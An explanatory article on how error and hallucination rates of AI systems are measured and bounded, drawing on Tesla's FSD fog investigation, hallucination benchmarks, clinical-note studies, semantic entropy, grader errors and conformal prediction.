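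NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's own files contained further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

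Here one recogniser failed to detect the vehicle ahead, and another failed to detect the glare or dust. The second has its own hits, misses and false alarms. An alert just before impact is no use, so a tester has to set a minimum warning time before counting results.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the warning system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but it would not necessarily have prevented them.

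On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and includes six more possibly related incidents. Dividing nine by 3.2 million would not give an error rate, because most of those cars were not driving themselves through fog at any given moment and, as with Cummings's crash data, errors that cause no crash go uncounted. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that some went unreported as a result. A letter published in June by Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation and accuses Tesla of promoting FSD's safety with similarly incomplete statistics.

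Better numbers may come from NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which in July asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the density of the fog where Tesla knows it. It also asked how long the system takes to notice an obscured view and how long it takes to alert the driver. A harbour would need the same kinds of measurement for its cameras. NHTSA also wants test results for direct photon counting, a technique that Tesla told investors in April 2025 removes the effect of glare, and the miles driven each month in each driving mode. The mileage would supply a denominator for FSD as a whole, but not for FSD in fog, because the request does not break the miles down by weather.

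NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one on individual crashes. The analysis could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, as Transport Topics reported in March, but by late 2026 the regulator had announced neither a recall nor an end to the case. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) has a timeline that runs past 13 October, when a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California, but lists no step in the case after the March upgrade. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on or that visibility contributed to the crash, so it would be premature to add it to the nine.

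### What a usable figure states

The harbour's 2 per cent false alarm rate is per image. If the camera takes one image a second, that is about 72 false alarms an hour, though many will be the same wave crest in successive images. The miss rate also depends on the unit. If a boat appears in 100 images and the system draws a box around it in 40, the miss rate is 60 per cent by image and zero by vessel. The vessel is the better unit for the officer, provided the first box appears early enough to act on.

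A figure the board could use would also have to include the conditions, the threshold and how often vessels pass. It might read: "In 400 hours of recordings with visibility between 500 metres and 1 kilometre, 150 vessels over 6 metres long came up the channel. At a threshold of 0.5, the recogniser failed to mark 12 of them before they were within 600 metres of the entrance. It raised three false alarms an hour, counting each object once."

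From this the board can work out a miss rate of 8 per cent and a precision of about 10 per cent, because the officer would have had 138 real alarms and 1,200 false ones. If traffic in the same fog were twenty times as heavy and the other rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 70 per cent, and the recogniser would miss 240 vessels instead of 12.

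## How fabrication is measured and why published rates differ

Counting the details that a language model fabricates, such as a boat's cargo, takes more decisions than counting the boats that a recognition system misses. A tester has to split each report into claims, choose what to check them against, label each one and decide what to divide the number of fabricated claims by. Two careful testers who make these decisions differently can publish very different rates for the same model.

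### From a report to a rate

Suppose the harbour's report includes the sentence "The tanker Maria is due from Rotterdam at 06:00 with 40,000 tonnes of crude oil." The tester splits it into claims that can each be true or false separately: Maria is a tanker, she is coming from Rotterdam, she is due at 06:00, she carries crude oil, and the oil weighs 40,000 tonnes. If the model invented the tonnage, one claim in five is a fabrication. Adding easy facts to the report, such as the date and the name of the port, would lower that rate without making the officer any safer.

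Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide a fabrication. "Maria is late because of engine trouble" contains the claims that she is late and that she had engine trouble. If the documents confirm both but show that a strike caused the delay, a checker who verifies only those two claims will pass the sentence even though its stated cause is false.

The tester then chooses a reference to check claims against, either the source documents or the world, which in practice means an authoritative publication. A fabrication is a claim that neither supports, so the harbour's tester needs both. The tester would look up only the claims that the documents don't support.

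Testers need rules for labelling answers that are nearly right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test uses four labels. In the paper's example, a question asks how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. A stricter tester could mark "25" as incorrect, which would make models that often round seem to fabricate more.

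### Three denominators

The choice of denominator can change the rate even more. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 10. With $c$ for correct, $w$ for wrong and $d$ for declined, a tester can report any of these:

$$\frac{w}{c+w+d} = 30\%, \qquad \frac{w}{c+w} = 33\%, \qquad \frac{w}{w+d} = 75\%.$$

The first rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The second is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is what the duty officer needs to know when an answer is already on the screen. The third excludes the questions the model answered correctly and measures how many of the rest it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. This helps an engineer who is trying to make the model decline when it doesn't have the right answer.

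The three can rank models in different orders, as these invented results show:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% | 75% |
| B | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9% | 9% | 90% |
| C | 10 | 20 | 70 | 20% | 67% | 22% |

Model B gives the fewest wrong answers but has the highest rate in the last column, because that column counts only the ten questions B didn't get right. Model C has the lowest rate in that column, but two of every three answers it gives are wrong. An officer would be much better off with B, at least for questions like these.

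### The range from 22 to 94 per cent

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives hallucination rates for 26 models that range from 22 to 94 per cent. The top figure sounds as if a model invents nearly everything it writes. But the rates come from AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues define them with the third denominator:

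$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

Here $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of questions the model declined. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B gave a wrong answer to 94 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly. This figure alone doesn't show how many questions those were.

The 6,000 questions are also hard by design. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each has one short, exact answer. Software generated them from authoritative sources, and Artificial Analysis tested them on models from many leading developers to make sure they were difficult enough. The models had no documents or search engine and were told to answer only if confident. The harbour's language model works from documents it is given, so neither end of the range is a forecast of how often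 it will invent a cargo.

Readers can convert the published figures to the other denominators. In Jackson and colleagues' first results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered 16 per cent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49 of every 100 questions wrongly (81 per cent of the remaining 61), and Haiku about 22 (26 per cent of the remaining 84). Leaving out partly correct answers, 56 per cent of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, as were 58 per cent of Haiku's. Haiku's hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5's because it declined to answer far more often, but someone reading an answer from either model on this test had about the same chance of being misled.

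The AI Index's chapter highlights can also mislead readers, because they put the range of 22 to 94 per cent in a paragraph about whether models can tell knowledge from belief, next to a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent. That fall comes from a different test, KaBLE, which has 13,000 questions and covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the test presented a false statement as the user's own belief. Neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek R1, the other model in the paragraph, is among the 26 in the hallucination chart.

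The body of the chapter distinguishes the two tests, but people who relied on the highlights did not. A summary by United Nations University attributes the range to the belief test. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) treats GPT-4o's fall as a sign that hallucination rates are unstable, and concludes that governance systems must assume any output might be confidently wrong. That may be sound advice for an organisation buying AI, but these figures don't establish it.

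### Current results from three kinds of test

Most published tests of fabrication belong to one of three families:

| Test | What the model receives | What testers check against | Usual denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | A question only | Published facts | Varies, as above |
| Summaries | A text to summarise | That text | Summaries written |
| Professional tasks | Files and a brief | The files and a list of requirements | Tasks attempted |

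The newest results for factual questions come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent. The lowest rate in the AI Index was 22 per cent. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and warns that most models' net scores (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell as a result. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers its net score but does not change its hallucination rate, because correct answers are not in that rate's denominator. The change of questions alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 22 to 4 per cent.

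A model can have a low hallucination rate and still have low accuracy. Argon's hallucination rate is 4 per cent, but it is not among the top three models by net score, and the third has 46. Together, these figures imply that Argon answered fewer than half the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1, the model with the net score of 46, has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. It must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 69 per cent and means that about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Whether Argon's missing answers or Fable's wrong ones would do more damage depends on what the officer does when the model doesn't answer.

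A common worry about such tests is that developers train their models on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on the public and private sets differed by an average of 0.2 points. Memorised answers therefore seem to have had little effect on the results.

Summary tests give much lower figures. The AI Index reports results from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells document-search software. The leaderboard measures how often models hallucinate when summarising news articles. The 15 best models did so in 1.8 to 5.4 per cent of summaries, and only three were below 4 per cent. The year before, the best models had rates of 1.3 to 2.9 per cent, but these were different models, so the increase doesn't show that any model got worse. Most of the 15 were small, and none was a flagship model of late 2026.

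Stanford HAI warns that the scales of the two tests are not directly comparable. A summary test gives the model an article containing the facts and counts sound summaries in the denominator. AA-Omniscience gives the model nothing to read and excludes correct answers from the denominator. A model could therefore score 3 per cent on one and 80 per cent on the other without behaving inconsistently. The harbour's report is more like a summary than a quiz, but a manifest may have a blank cargo line, whereas news articles are complete, fluent texts. A summary test on news would rarely include such a gap, which seems the condition most likely to lead a model to invent a cargo.

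Tests of professional work come closer to real use, but usually produce a single score for the whole job. Artificial Analysis runs one based on 120 private tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The tasks cover 24 areas of legal practice, and three judges mark each piece of work against a list of criteria. The current version also compares the work with the source documents, and a piece that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This rule makes sense for a law firm that wants to know how often it could use the result. But the score is not a fabrication rate, because a task that fails for an invented precedent scores the same as one that fails for a missing clause.

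### Fabrications and omissions in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model made errors when writing clinical notes from consultation transcripts. They tested 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Clinicians checked each sentence against the transcript and graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise.

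| | Opportunities | Errors | Rate | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) | 107 (56%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) | 1,426 (83%) |

The two rates have different denominators. Omissions look a little over twice as common as hallucinations when the rates are compared, but they were nine times as common per note, averaging 3.8 against 0.4. A hallucination was more likely to be serious, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The omission rate may also understate the problem, because the transcript sentences it counts include greetings and small talk that a good note should leave out. If only half of the transcript sentences had belonged in the notes, the model would have omitted about 7 per cent of that half.

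People who cite the study often need only one of its figures and leave out the one for omissions. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites the 1.47 per cent in a discussion of hallucination in therapy chatbots. The omission figure might matter more to a harbour officer who needs to know about flammable cargo.

A doctor reads notes, not isolated sentences. If each sentence had an independent chance of 1.47 per cent of being a hallucination, the share of 40-sentence notes with at least one would be

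$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

At a rate of about one hallucinated sentence in 68, nearly half of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, for which the same formula gives 35 per cent. For major hallucinations alone, the figure for a 40-sentence note is about 23 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that misidentifies which relative had a heart attack may get several sentences wrong in a row. Notes of 40 sentences would contain 0.59 hallucinations on average however these were distributed. That would mean 59 per cent of notes were affected if no note had more than one, but only 20 per cent if each affected note had three. A rate per note should therefore come from counting affected notes directly, which takes no extra work once clinicians have marked the sentences.

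The 1.47 per cent is also an average over all 18 combinations, including ones that the researchers later improved. They report that better prompts and workflows brought major errors below the rates that other studies had found in notes written by people. That is encouraging, but having doctors write notes from the same transcripts would have been a stronger comparison. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells software of this kind, so an independent replication would be valuable.

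### Detection by semantic entropy

Checking 12,999 sentences by hand is too slow to do while a duty officer waits for a report. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs no reference. It assumes that a model that makes something up will often make up something different the next time. The method targets what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts.

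The software first runs the same question through the model several times, for instance ten, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if a second language model judges that each implies the other. "The cargo is grain" and "she carries grain" go into one group. "She carries wheat" goes into another, because wheat implies grain but grain does not imply wheat. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group or, more simply, counts them. It then computes the entropy $H$, the measure of indecision used earlier for ensembles, using each group's share of the total as its probability. A high value suggests that the answer is a guess.

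Suppose the model is asked ten times what Maria is carrying. If the answers are worded differently but all mean grain, they form one group and the entropy is zero. If four answers mean grain, three coal, two fertiliser and one explosives, the entropy is about 1.85 bits, and the software can flag the cargo for checking. Without grouping by meaning, the ten wordings of "grain" would count as separate answers with an entropy of 3.3 bits, and the software would flag the cargo even though all ten answers agree.

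Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve averaged 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. A wrong answer therefore had higher semantic entropy than a right one about four times in five, so any threshold will let some wrong answers through and flag some right ones. For longer texts, the researchers split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much the answers varied.

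The method fails when the model is consistently wrong. If training has taught the harbour's model that ships from a certain port carry grain, it may write "grain" all ten times for a manifest with a blank cargo line. The entropy is then zero even though the model invented the cargo. Koenecke and colleagues looked for inventions that changed between two runs of Whisper, so they would likewise have missed any that stayed the same. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they can answer the same question correctly in another setting. Consistency is evidence that the model isn't guessing at random, but it doesn't establish that the answer is right.

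Comparing repeated answers can also flag correct ones as fabricated. If the officer asks for one example of a ship that carries dangerous goods, ten different answers may all be correct. The second model, which groups the answers by meaning, can also misjudge whether "fuel" and "diesel" mean the same thing in context. Answering every question ten times takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering it once.

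Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation and refine the grouping of answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal values during a single answer, which removes most of the extra computation. This resembles the finding that Whisper's internal values differ before it invents text. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity, so that "grain" and "wheat" count as closer than "grain" and "explosives". Neither change helps with an error the model repeats every time, because both methods still measure disagreement among its possible answers. In the harbour example, a comparison with the manifest would catch the repeated "grain" that semantic entropy misses.

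### Errors by automated graders

Most large tests now use a language model to do the comparing, because people are slow and expensive. Such a grader is in effect a recogniser, since it puts each claim or answer into one of a few categories, and it has misses and false alarms like any other. If it finds a share $s$ of the fabrications and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the sound claims, a true fabrication rate $p$ will appear as

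$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

A grader might find 90 per cent of fabrications and wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound sentences. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, 15 of them fabricated, it would flag about 14 of the fabrications and 49 of the sound sentences. The measured rate would be 6.3 per cent, about four times the true rate of 1.5 per cent, and most of the flagged sentences would be sound. If the sample contained no fabrications, the grader would still report a rate of about 5 per cent.

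A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can work backwards:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

With the right values, this correction recovers the 1.5 per cent. If the tester believes $f$ is 4 per cent when it is really 5, the corrected rate comes out at 2.6 per cent. Small errors in $f$ have large effects when fabrications are rare, so gaps of a point or two between models on a summary test may be partly due to the grader, which might, for instance, raise more false alarms on one model's style of writing.

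Artificial Analysis tried four models as graders for AA-Omniscience and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed most closely with people's. Repeating the test ten times on a sample of models hardly changed their net scores, so the ranking is repeatable, but a grader that always misgrades a certain kind of answer would do so all ten times. Short factual answers are also easier to grade than output with less clear categories, where Atwany and colleagues' grader found hallucinations from a speech recogniser that has no text generator.

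The most direct test of graders is the error-injection experiment by Farrow and colleagues, whose thirteen types of medical error were described earlier. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three collections used to test medical AI. Each collection has a rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model checks one by one. A second model, which did not see the criteria, inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The researchers then scored both versions with the collection's rubric. If the rubric detected the error, the altered answer would score lower.

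The most common result in all three collections was a tie. A win for the original answer counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an average of 0.5 is chance. The highest average was 0.599, on HealthBench, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered answer. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with eleven on HealthBench, the average was near chance. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score essentially unchanged.

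The rubrics missed errors mainly because no criterion covered the fact that had been changed. A rubric can include a criterion for telling a patient with chest pain to seek help, which makes that omission relatively easy to catch, but it can't list every wrong dose in advance. Dosage errors and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least well, even though the doctors and other reviewers agreed that such errors could change a patient's care. Replacing the grader did not solve the problem, since two other grading models gave broadly similar results on 2,039 pairs.

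A separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers supports the same conclusion. When the researchers stripped their detailed rubrics of the criteria that checked specific facts, the score on the hardest hallucinations fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6 to 39 per cent. Suhas and colleagues describe a related weakness in older automatic measures, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. A well-written false answer can share most of its words with a true one, as with "take 50 mg daily" and "take 500 mg daily".

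Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added each of the thirteen error types to the rubric as a criterion. The grader then caught 90.6 per cent of the fabricated evidence and 61.8 per cent of the treatment errors, but the new criteria specified the type of error to look for. It also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended, so a grader of this kind would penalise a medical model for citing recent studies.

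The second remedy was to split each answer into claims and search for evidence on each. The researchers used it on 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. The software picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7 per cent of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5 per cent of those, so it caught about 78 per cent of the errors the rubric had missed. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3 per cent of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody had verified that o3's answers were free of errors.

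The two percentages also count different things, since one is a share of inserted errors and the other is a share of whole answers. A checker that is right about nearly every claim can still raise a false doubt about most error-free answers. For example, if it wrongly flags 4 per cent of sound claims, independently, about 56 per cent of error-free answers with 20 claims will contain a false flag.

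The inserted errors were artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to find. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that a high score on a medical rubric means fabrication is rare. The harbour could plant invented cargoes in some of its own reports and measure how many its grader finds. People could then check random samples of the claims the grader passed and the claims it flagged. The planted cargoes would give an estimate of $s$, and the checked samples would show how many sound claims the grader flags and how many natural fabrications it lets through.

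## How far testing can bound a single error rate

Suppose people check 300 of the harbour's reports and find no fabrication in any of them. That is enough to put a bound on the true rate. If a share $p$ of all reports contains a fabrication, and the reports are independent, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper bound $U$ is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance. For $n$ clean trials,

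$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. The 300 clean reports therefore support a bound of 1 per cent. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean reports, and the rate of one in a million that might make unpredictable fabrications tolerable would take three million.

A test with failures also gives an upper bound on the error rate, but a higher one than a test of the same size without failures. One failure in $n$ trials gives a bound of about $4.7/n$, so the harbour would need 47,000 reports instead of 30,000 to reach the same bound. The recogniser that failed to mark 12 of 150 vessels in time had a measured miss rate of 8 per cent, with an upper bound of about 13 per cent.

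Drug researchers use the same rule of three to limit the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who review such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In the harbour, if the checkers notice only a share $s$ of fabrications, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. If they miss half and find none in 300 reports, the bound is 2 per cent rather than 1.

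### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

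Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that a tester would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the failure rate, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is

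$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can end up with even odds of a million failure-free hours only if they gave it nearly even odds before the test.

Finding and fixing faults isn't enough to reach a very low error rate, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and each later repair improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A good record on earlier projects helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is 11/12.

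Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found it still valid. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

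Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run faster than they run in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing that would take 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second would take 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. The harbour's language model is also slow enough to qualify. It writes three reports a day, so 30,000 reports represent 27 years of service, but it could write that many from archived documents in days.

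Someone still has to decide whether each report is right. At ten minutes a report, that takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that cheap computing allows enormous simulated tests, so the doubt is then about whether the test equipment and whatever judges the answers are reliable.

### Clusters, new versions and missing conditions

The rule of three counts independent trials, and sentences from the same document are rarely independent. Statisticians often correct for this with the correlation $\rho$ between errors in the same document. With $n$ sentences in documents of $m$ sentences each, the effective number of trials is roughly

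$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For 12,000 sentences in notes of 40 sentences, with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 8.8 and the effective number is about 1,400. If all 12,000 sentences were sound, the bound would be about 0.2 per cent, not the 0.025 per cent calculated from the raw count. The tester would also have to take the 0.2 from another test, because a test without errors can't show how errors cluster. Counting the 300 notes instead is safer and gives a bound of 1 per cent of notes.

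The same correction widens the margin around published rates. Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent in clinical notes. Treating the sentences as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.3 to 1.7 per cent, but a correlation of 0.2 between sentences in the same note would widen it to about 0.9 to 2.0 per cent. Camera images are even more closely correlated. Ten minutes of video of one tug, at an image a second, yields 600 images, but they count as little more than one trial.

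A bound also applies to only one version of a system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so evidence from before a repair counts only if the tester is confident that the repair introduced no new fault. For a language model, a new version can be a supplier's update or a change to the harbour's own instructions. OpenAI's changes to Whisper during 2023 removed most of the fabrications that Koenecke and colleagues had found that spring, so the error rate measured in the spring no longer described the service.

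The most serious weakness is a test that omits some of the conditions the system will meet in use. Suppose the recogniser marks all of 30,000 separate vessels in clear weather, which bounds its clear-weather miss rate at 1 in 10,000. If 5 per cent of vessels arrive in fog and it misses a fifth of those, its overall miss rate is at least 1 per cent, a hundred times the bound. Testing it on more vessels in clear weather would lower the calculated bound without changing the real miss rate.

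### Conformal prediction with 500 cases

Instead of measuring the error rate of a fixed output, a tester can adjust the output until its error rate meets a target. Conformal prediction is a method for doing this with any model, whatever its internal design. The harbour could use it for vessel types, with a target of at most 5 per cent errors:

1. Collect 500 vessels of known type that the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
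2. For each vessel, take the recogniser's score for the true type and subtract it from 1. The result is large when the recogniser did badly.
3. Sort the 500 results from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $501 \times 0.95 = 475.95$, so the cut-off is the 476th smallest.
4. For each new vessel, report every type whose result is no greater than the cut-off.

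If the 476th result is 0.83, the software reports every type that scores at least 0.17. A vessel that scores 0.62 for tanker, 0.27 for cargo ship and less than 0.17 for every other type appears as "tanker or cargo ship". The output is an error only if the true type is not in the list.

The proof is short. If the new vessel is drawn in the same way as the 500, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 positions among them. It falls in one of the first 476 with probability 476/501, or just over 95 per cent. According to *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), the probability also can't exceed the target by more than $1/(n+1)$, which here means 95.2 per cent. (Tied results can push it higher.)

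The harbour can set its threshold for marking vessels in the same way. It takes 500 known vessels, notes the highest score each received, and sets the threshold at the 25th lowest of these scores. A new vessel then has at least a 95 per cent chance of being marked. This procedure does not limit false alarms, so there may be a great many.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 500 vessels that the harbour might have collected. For the one set it did collect, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 7 per cent. Taking the 484th smallest result instead of the 476th gives at least 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no more than 5 per cent, which is the same kind of bound as the zero-failure tests give.

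The method also does not solve the shortage of evidence about rare failures. The formula requires $\alpha$ to be at least $1/(n+1)$, so a 5 per cent target needs at least 19 calibration cases and a target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. With only the minimum number of cases, the cut-off would be the worst result in the set, and the software might list nearly every type for nearly every vessel.

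### Removing claims until the rest meet the target

Nobody can list every possible report, so the version of the method for text shortens the report instead. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims and give each a confidence score. People label the claims in every calibration answer, and the software finds the lowest cut-off for each answer that would leave only supported claims. As before, with 500 answers and a 5 per cent target, the software takes the 476th smallest of these cut-offs. It then deletes from a new answer every claim that scores below that value.

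In the sentence about the tanker Maria, the invented tonnage might score 0.4 and the four true claims 0.8 or more. Any cut-off just above 0.4 would be enough for that report. Another report might contain an invented engine failure that scores 0.93, and it would need a cut-off above that. If more than about 5 per cent of the calibration reports contain inventions that score this high, the cut-off shared by all reports rises above 0.93, and most of the true claims about Maria are removed along with the invented one.

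Mohri and Hashimoto got their best scores by asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how often each claim reappeared. A fabrication that the model repeats every time will score highly, just as it would escape detection by semantic entropy. But calibration accounts for such fabrications by raising the cut-off, which makes the answers shorter while the target still holds.

They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections and labelled the answers themselves, after finding extensive errors in earlier researchers' crowdsourced labels. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80 per cent but removed around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the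 claims.

The target does not penalize omissions. If the filter deletes "the cargo is flammable" from a report, the report still counts as a success if the remaining claims are all true. An empty report also counts as a success. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) therefore describes the quality of a filtered answer that meets the target as the number of claims it retains.

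Deleting claims one at a time can also leave a conclusion without its premise. The filter might remove "a strike has closed the terminal" and keep "so Maria will arrive a day late". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to keep a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. This requires a map of which claims depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that a reliable map may not exist in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards text with high confidence scores instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports more useful answers at the same target error rate, especially where claims depend on each other.

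Researchers also limit different error rates. Mohri and Hashimoto mainly limit the share of answers that contain any unsupported claim. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, limits the expected share of unsupported claims among those it keeps. If that limit were 5 per cent, every 20-claim report could contain one unsupported claim.

Some of the tests are small. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) set targets of 90 and 95 per cent for questions whose answers combine several documents. It divided 60 questions into calibration and test cases in 100 different ways. Repeating the division shows how much the result depends on the split, but there are still only 60 independent questions.

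### Fog, new questions and exchangeability

All of these guarantees assume that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 501 cases is equally likely. If the cases were shuffled, no one could use the results to pick out the new one more reliably than by guessing. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it is still a strong one to make about a harbour.

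Calibrating the cut-off in clear weather does not guarantee the same error rate in fog. If the harbour calibrates in clear weather, about 5 per cent of clear-weather vessels will have results above the cut-off. In fog, the score for the true type may fall for almost every vessel, and a third of them might have results above the cut-off. The software would still apply the same cut-off, but its error rate would be 33 per cent.

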